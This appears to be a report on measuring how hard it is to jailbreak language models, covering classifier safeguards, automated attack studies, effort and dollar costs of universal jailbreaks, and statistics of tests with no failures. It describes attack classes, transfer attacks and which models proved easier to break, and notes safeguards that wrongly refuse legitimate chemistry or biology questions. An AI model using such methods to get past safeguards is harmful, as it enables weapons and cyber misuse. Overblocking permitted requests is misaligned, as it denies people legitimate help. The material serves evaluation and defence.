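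GPT-Red is a more recent example. It reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, but its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios. Its success against the older models shows that it isn't a poor attacker, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model may have learned to resist this attacker in particular. On harder sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. Some of those failures may be grading errors, but the range is still a reason to test with an attacker that the model wasn't trained against.

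### The second generation of classifiers

Further testing after the first exercises showed that attackers could get past the classifiers by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads both together. This worked better but used more compute, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that selects which exchanges to send to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's activations, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

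Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems by counting high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
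| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. The clearest improvement is that the safeguard adds little computation, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1% on one of the company's larger models.

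The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker. At the two-stage system's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Both probabilities assume discoveries are independent. Anthropic also changed other things between exercises, including the model behind the filters, half of the questions and the size of the prizes. The final version may well be better than the first, but a single discovery can't show that it is better than the two-stage system.

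No participant in the bounty on the two-stage system found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty alone would have given Anthropic too favourable a picture of it.

False blocks fell by about a third in the 2026 comparison, from 0.073% of live traffic with the first-generation system to 0.05% with the final version. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it starts from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final version refuses slightly more than the two-stage system. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would still refuse 500 of them, probably including many from people with legitimate reasons to ask about chemistry or biology.

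### Automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used only automated attacks. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An open-weight model with its refusals removed attacked each target, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. There were four classes of attack: tree search and iterative refinement, which adapt to the target's replies, and one-shot persuasion and fixed obfuscation, which do not.

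A fast grader flagged apparent successes during the attacks. A panel of five models from five companies then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed that the answer was harmful. The panel greatly changed some results. For iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, it confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers, which lowered the success rate from about 49% to 7.7%.

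| Attack class | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The first two models show the same gap between adaptive and fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues found. A test using only fixed obfuscation would have made both look almost unbreakable. Franco made nearly 47,000 such attempts against each model but didn't try them on a more vulnerable one, so it is hard to tell how much the low success rates reflect strong safeguards rather than outdated attacks.

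The newest model does worst in the combined row, which is the only fair comparison of all three models. Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from giving no answer more often. It replied to 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). An attacker gains nothing from an empty reply, so the original rates are still the right measure of protection. But they may overstate how well Fable 5 would resist if an attacker found a way to make it reply more often.

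Counting only the attempts that got a reply barely changes the results for persuasion. The success rates are then 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade. The main reason for doubt is that a newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise the success of every attack class about equally, but the increase was much larger for persuasion. The effect may not be equal, though, because a one-shot attack depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for poor writing with more attempts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

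The ranking also depends partly on how many votes the panel requires. Fable 5 always does best, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough. The panel never saw successes that the first grader missed, so the true rates could be higher. But Franco did not model the filters, system prompts and monitoring of a finished product, which would make real attacks harder.

Success rates varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, and attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded for 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 had the best average but was the weakest of the three on misinformation, where attacks succeeded for 21.7% of requests. A company choosing between these models should therefore look first at the results for the harms its own product could cause.

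## Measuring the effort needed to get past the safeguards

Franco's success rates show how often attacks on three models worked, but not how hard it would be for one person to find an attack that keeps working. An average can hide that difficulty. Suppose testers try 20 jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests against two models, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed against each, a rate of 5%. Every jailbreak works on two or three requests against model A, while against model B one jailbreak works on all 50 and the other 19 never work. Model B's safeguards are much weaker in practice, because anyone who finds that one jailbreak can use it for every request.

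The success rate can also hide the number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts would record a 100% success rate for both models. Computer security has long used a more informative measure, the work factor, which is the amount of computing an attacker needs to break a system. For language models, testers have measured effort in attempts, expert hours, computing power and dollars.

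### Attempts

The safety-testing company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The first two columns of figures below come from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and cover two models released in November 2026. The last two columns follow from the first two if attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Attempts for an even chance, chemical | Attempts for an even chance, biological |
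|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 | 11 |

At a success rate of 1.4%, a patient person who made 50 attempts in an afternoon would have about a 50% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. However, real attackers' attempts are far from independent. In Gray Swan's public contests, participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill probably made a large difference too.

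Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Cisco, a networking and security company, attacked 15 models with single messages and then with conversations of several turns. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single messages succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but conversations succeeded 11.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.7% against GPT-5.4. Against three Amazon models, conversations succeeded less often than single messages.

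### Expert hours

The time that skilled people need is a more natural measure for universal jailbreaks, which may take many attempts to develop but very few to use. The risk estimate in the example safety case also depends on this time. The best-known trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some categories of malicious request. Davies, who works at the institute, reported that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a model would be misleading.

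Davies attributes this progress to engineering work on safeguards. But seven hours is only one working day, far short of the roughly seven weeks specified in the invented hospital requirement. A novice working alone would probably take longer than the institute's experts. By December 2025, the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and hours are hard to compare over time. Experts apply what they learned from the last model to the next one, so if a newer model takes the same team longer, its safeguards have probably improved by more than the hours suggest. Better tools also reduce the expert hours needed. An automated search may run for a week after an expert spends an hour setting it up, but only that hour would count as expert time. Testers should therefore report the team's experience, tools and machine time along with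 the hours.

### Computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses, which makes it possible to compare attacks that work in very different ways. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) needs roughly 2NL operations to process L tokens. They plot the share of harmful requests an attack has unlocked against the average computing used so far, and read off how much computing it takes to unlock 50% of the requests.

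The researchers tried three classes of attack, with up to ten queries per request. The first used ready-made templates, the second had another model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third used the target model's internal calculations to search for text that weakens its refusals. The table shows the results, in trillions of operations, for four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

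| Version of Tulu 3 | Templates | Rewriting | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any safety or chat training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | 50% not reached | 50% not reached |
| After further training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After final training on tasks with checkable answers | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The model was hardest to attack after the first stage of training. After the final stage, which produces the version people would normally use, a template attack needed only half as much computation. A developer that tests its safeguards before the last stage of training could therefore publish overly favourable results.

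Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training. With the extra training, the success rate within ten queries fell from 98% to 75% for rewriting but rose from 36% to 67% for the internal search. In the safety-trained model, a template attack needed the most computing for harassment, about five times as much as for cybercrime, which needed the least.

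Computing power is less suitable for comparing models of different sizes. Reaching a 50% success rate with the internal search took 20 times as much computing for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as for one with half a billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computing even if its safeguards are no better, yet the researchers treat the increase as greater resistance. The larger model was somewhat more resistant, since the attack's success rate within ten queries was 73%, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

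The paper's totals also look too low. By its own formula, the grader uses about 32 trillion operations to read a single answer, which is more than several of the totals for a whole attack. The comparisons are more useful than the absolute numbers, but they cover only small open models. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for a closed model if its developer keeps the number of parameters secret.

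### The cost of a second-hand jailbreak

All of these measures can describe either the work of finding a jailbreak or the work of using one that already exists. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) pointed out that an attack that only looks up a ready-made jailbreak would count as needing no computation. The paper described such jailbreaks as having limited value because developers are likely to patch them, but FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

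An attacker can also do most of the work on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack text on a half-billion-parameter model and then used it on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, where it succeeded on 15% of requests. More searching on the small model hardly raised that figure. Attacks developed this way would still be a problem for developers that rely on spotting repeated failed attempts, because most of those attempts would take place on the attacker's own computer.

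### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues tried to estimate what it takes to find a universal jailbreak from scratch. They collected 67 techniques: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 that add something to make the model more compliant, 17 that change the form of the text or convert it to another medium, and six scripted follow-up messages. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online communities. The team rewrote most of them because developers tend to patch wording that has circulated widely.

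The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which the team tested 1,500. A computer chose 1,000 at random. One experienced red teamer chose the other 500, using techniques that tend to work. Both sets were spread roughly evenly over the 23 techniques that carry the request, so the red teamer couldn't concentrate on a favourite.

All 1,500 attacks are fixed. Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but Timm and colleagues left them out because a separate search against each model would have taken too many resources at this scale.

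Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests for four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team avoided most of these by testing in three stages and dropping combinations that did badly. It made each decision separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Harmful requests in each domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%), which makes the jailbreak universal |

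The first stage took 240,000 attempts and was unlikely to discard an effective jailbreak. A jailbreak that registers a success on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing, compared with about 11% for one that registers a success on 25%. In the final results, from mid-July 2026, the four models fell into two very different pairs.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
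|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each of these jailbreaks was universal in at least one of the five domains. Neither search found any for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the expert's list would usually need to try only one or two combinations on Grok. But expert and random attacks did well and badly in much the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find out which domains need attention, though not to estimate how quickly an expert would succeed.

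Both weak models did better in biology. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although ten of the expert's combinations had worked on Grok 4.3. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

Filters outside the model may explain this. When the team sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, at least 97% of the biology requests to Gemini were blocked before the model could answer, but less than 3% of the requests in any other domain were. Grok's figures were at least 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and below 9% elsewhere. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apparently know how to build such a filter but had not extended it to every dangerous subject.

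### Two kinds of dollar figure

The study's most quoted result is that a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calculated these figures by dividing the money it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this average. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on one idea are counted as ten separate discoveries.

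They therefore also model an attacker who takes candidate jailbreaks in random order, gives each a quick test, examines the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first that proves universal. With simplified symbols, the expected cost is:

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Average price of one attempt, from the length of the text and the developer's prices | $0.02 |
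| K₁ | Attempts in the quick test | 8 |
| K₂ | Attempts in the thorough test, including the first 8 | 103 |
| s | Average chance that a candidate passes the quick test | 5% |
| V / W | Candidates the attacker goes through before one passes both tests | 200 |
| D | Redundancy factor, which is higher when the successful candidates resemble each other | 1.5 |

The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and the 5% that pass get another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75. The total is then $0.02 × 12.75 × 200 × 1.5 = $76.50. If the attacker skipped the quick test and made all 103 attempts with every candidate, the cost would be about $618.

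The value of 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many attempts are needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%. V is the number of candidates, and W is the sum of their estimated chances of passing both tests. If 1,000 candidates have chances that add up to 5, the attacker goes through 200 on average to find one that passes both. For the thorough test, the researchers ignore candidates that succeed on less than half of requests and treat those above 90% as fully reliable.

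The modelled costs for the two weaker models were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | No universal jailbreak found | No universal jailbreak found |

FAR.AI's $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The full report contradicts this, because it found no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

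The post also gives a cost of $24 for cyber, which it calls Grok's weakest domain, but in the modelled figures cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of each other, or only just passed the 75% threshold. Either would raise the modelled cost without affecting the average. Anyone who quotes a price for a jailbreak should therefore say which calculation it comes from.

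### How far to trust the prices

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates. Timm and colleagues changed the size and strictness of the quick test and recalculated the costs. Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to about $3,300, but Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting. Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% lowered the modelled cost, partly because the thorough test then needs fewer attempts, but no real attacker would find a more reliable jailbreak cheaper to obtain.

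The redundancy factor is also questionable. Timm and colleagues argue that finding one of several scattered needles in a haystack is easier than finding a single, slightly bigger one. But their attacker tries candidates in random order. If 5 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker needs the same number of tries on average to find the first, whether the five are similar or completely different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block five similar ones with one repair. In the worked example, leaving out the factor would reduce the cost from $76.50 to $51.

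A more basic problem is that the cost depends on the developer's prices. If a company doubled its charges and changed nothing else, its model would appear twice as hard to break. The number of attempts doesn't depend on prices, so it would be useful to publish it next to the cost. In the example, the attacker makes 12.75 × 200 × 1.5 = 3,825 attempts.

The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts and, as the researchers acknowledge, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. The $76.50 estimate would be much too low for an attacker who had to start without the toolkit and far too high for one who already had the expert's list.

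### What "more than $14,200" means

When the random search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with about 3, the highest value plausible at 95% confidence after a search with no successes. With 1,000 candidates, this assumes that at most about 3 in 1,000 are universal jailbreaks, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. They report the cost as ">$14.2k".

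The figure is a minimum, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find. It is also a minimum for the average attacker. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of the minimum. The figure applies only to random searches through these 67 techniques, not to adaptive attacks or to a jailbreak that somebody else has already found.

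The same $14,200 minimum appears for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The formula should give these models different minimums unless their prices per attempt are identical, so the researchers seem to have used a common value. Either way, the figure can't show which of the four has the strongest biology safeguards. The claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares this minimum with $58. Because $58 is an average and $14,200 is modelled, comparing modelled costs within one domain is fairer. In chemistry, $14,200 is over 139 times Grok 4.5's $102, so the claim still holds there.

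### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The bar is deliberately low, and passing shows only that a model resists one collection of fixed attacks. Developers have no technical excuse for failing, because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly.

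The researchers recommend meeting the standard with several independent layers of safeguards, including training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also advise developers to test jailbreaks in combination. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures in the test.

The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would give developers a reason to fix known weaknesses, but version 1.0 doesn't limit how many legitimate requests a system can block, so a government should also test for that. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks to make it harder for developers to train on the test, and it plans to revise the standard as new attacks appear.

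### Comparing models as they change

The two-tier result has some independent support. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap* (2026), a security company's monthly review, ranked Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. But FAR.AI's prices are from July, and all four developers have since released newer models, so the order may have changed. A later version of F5's ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. Across the 24 models in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

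Newer comparisons don't necessarily measure effort. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. This corrects the main omission in FAR.AI's standard, and one of the index's five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. However, a company can't work out from a refusal rate whether an attacker would need ten minutes or a month to get past the safeguards.

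Measuring effort alone isn't enough either, because a jailbreak's difficulty may not reflect how much it unlocks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity rating modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The Amazon technique that led to the June export controls would presumably have scored low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same tasks.

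A company choosing a model mainly needs to know how much effort it takes to break that model. The risk to the public depends more on the cheapest model to break among those capable enough to help with the harm, because attackers can switch models. In July, Fable 5's resistance to chemical weapons requests did little to stop someone who could get equally useful help from Grok 4.5 after spending about $100.

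## What a test with no failures proves

When a random search found no universal jailbreak for a model, FAR.AI's researchers assumed that at most about 3 in 1,000 combinations would work. The 3 comes from a general rule for tests that find no failures, which applies equally to a thousand jailbreaks or a thousand questions about drug doses.

### The 95% upper bound

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of prompts, and testers send n prompts whose results are independent of each other. Each prompt has a 1 − p chance of not causing a failure, so the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which testers would get a clean result only 5% of the time:

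(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is roughly 3/n.

| Prompts, with no failures | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) | 0.14% |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful prompts. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compared eight test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts.

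The bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. It isn't an estimate of the failure rate, nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance would depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. Similarly, a 20-prompt test of a safeguard that never fails gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate, because the test is small.

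*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients a trial with "zero events" studied, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For a language model, thoroughness depends largely on the grader. If 520 prompts produce no detected failures, the rate of detected failures is probably below 0.57%. If the grader misses 23.6% of failures, as FAR.AI's did, the bound on the real failure rate rises to 0.57% / 0.764, or about 0.75%.

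### How often a flawed safeguard passes

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance that a safeguard with a known failure rate gets a clean result:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test with 520 prompts will usually catch a safeguard that fails once in 100 prompts, but it will nearly always miss one that fails once in 10,000. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, testers need 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

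The nursing company's invented requirement was that at most one in 2,000 answers about drug doses should be harmful. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs about 6,000 independent questions with no failures. But an app that gave a harmful answer only once in 10,000 questions, a fifth of the allowed rate, would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 6,000. The company could instead ask 9,500 questions and allow one failure, which gives the same 95% confidence and would let the better app pass about 75% of the time. The company has to choose the rule before it starts, because otherwise it could respond to each failure by adding questions until the result looked acceptable.

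Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. Two models that both have no failures on AdvBench may therefore have quite different failure rates.

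### Weighing a clean result against one failure

A bound doesn't tell a developer how much to change its mind. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the safeguard has a higher failure rate, p₁, divided by its probability if it has a lower one, p₀. For a clean result:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

As in the earlier calculation for red-team exercises, the old odds of the higher rate times this ratio give the new odds.

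Take 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The ratio for a clean result is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%. If the test finds exactly one failure, the ratio is:

(p₁ / p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 × 0.77 = 1.54

That raises the chance of the higher rate to 61%. The next table gives the result of the same calculation for other pairs of rates, always with 520 prompts and a starting chance of 50%.

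| Failure rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

When failures are rare, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. In the bottom row, the clean result changes the chance by less than one percentage point, while a single failure changes it by 16 points. If one failure rate is half the other, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. With 2,100 prompts, they are equally strong when the higher rate is about 1 in 3,000.

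Kaur concludes that above that point, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results may support the same conclusion. In the top row, even one failure makes the higher rate less likely, since a safeguard that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts. With 520 prompts, one failure has this effect whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%.

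The comparison also assumes that the developer only wants to know how often the model fails. For some harms, the developer needs to know whether anyone can get the model to help at all. A failure that testers can reproduce almost proves that someone can, but a test with no failures is little evidence that no one can.

How far the odds need to move depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only if the odds that the higher rate is the true one are 1 to 100 or less. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 9,204 when they are a tenth as high, and 92,097 when they are a hundredth as high. Once the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur advises developers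 to rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare, instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

### Why similar prompts count for less

All of these calculations assume independent results, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If a safeguard stops one version, it will probably stop the others, so the twentieth version adds little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which Leslie Kish developed for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to tests of language models:

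design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and if it is 1, all prompts in a group give the same result. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and ρ, the correlation between results for the same request, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 179 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as 26, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result would be 10.9%, compared with 0.57% for 520 independent prompts.

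With a ρ of 0.1, putting 179 into the formula gives a bound of about 1.7%, though Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets each request have its own failure rate, gives about 1.1%. Even this lower bound is nearly twice the one that ignores the grouping.

The loss can be much larger in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. Repeating a grader's judgement can add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark. The effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation between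 them, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand ratings would be worth less than two independent ones.

A developer can make a clean result look better by counting smaller units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check in which an evaluation method produced no false alarms on 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives 54 trials and lowers the bound to 5.4% without any new data. The study based its verdict on the 20 components and reported the finer count only as a description.

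### Responses, prompts and campaigns

An older example shows why developers need to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of them were harmful.

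If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts led to harmful responses about half the time, so not all of the failures were isolated accidents. A reader can't work out from these figures exactly how often users would receive a harmful response.

The two rates can also change very differently as testing continues. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They collected five responses to each prompt, then 150 in a separate run.

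| | 5 responses per prompt | 150 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful response | 771 (14%) | 1,554 (27%) |

The share of harmful responses hardly changed, but the number of prompts that had ever produced one doubled. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the short run, 790 failed in the long one. This isn't surprising, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing no failures in five responses. Some of the 790 may be grading errors, though. In a sample of 200 responses, a human reader agreed with only 81% of the failures that the automated grader reported, and grading 150 responses per prompt creates many chances for a mistake.

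The share of harmful responses is usually the better measure for accidents, and the number of prompts that can ever fail is better for misuse, because an attacker can keep asking. Testers who care about misuse should therefore sample each prompt many times, but they needn't sample every prompt equally often. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the short run to predict which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well.

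When an expert attacks a model adaptively, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. The expert bases each prompt on the response to the last, so if the starting idea is bad, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts a second trial only if the testers start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

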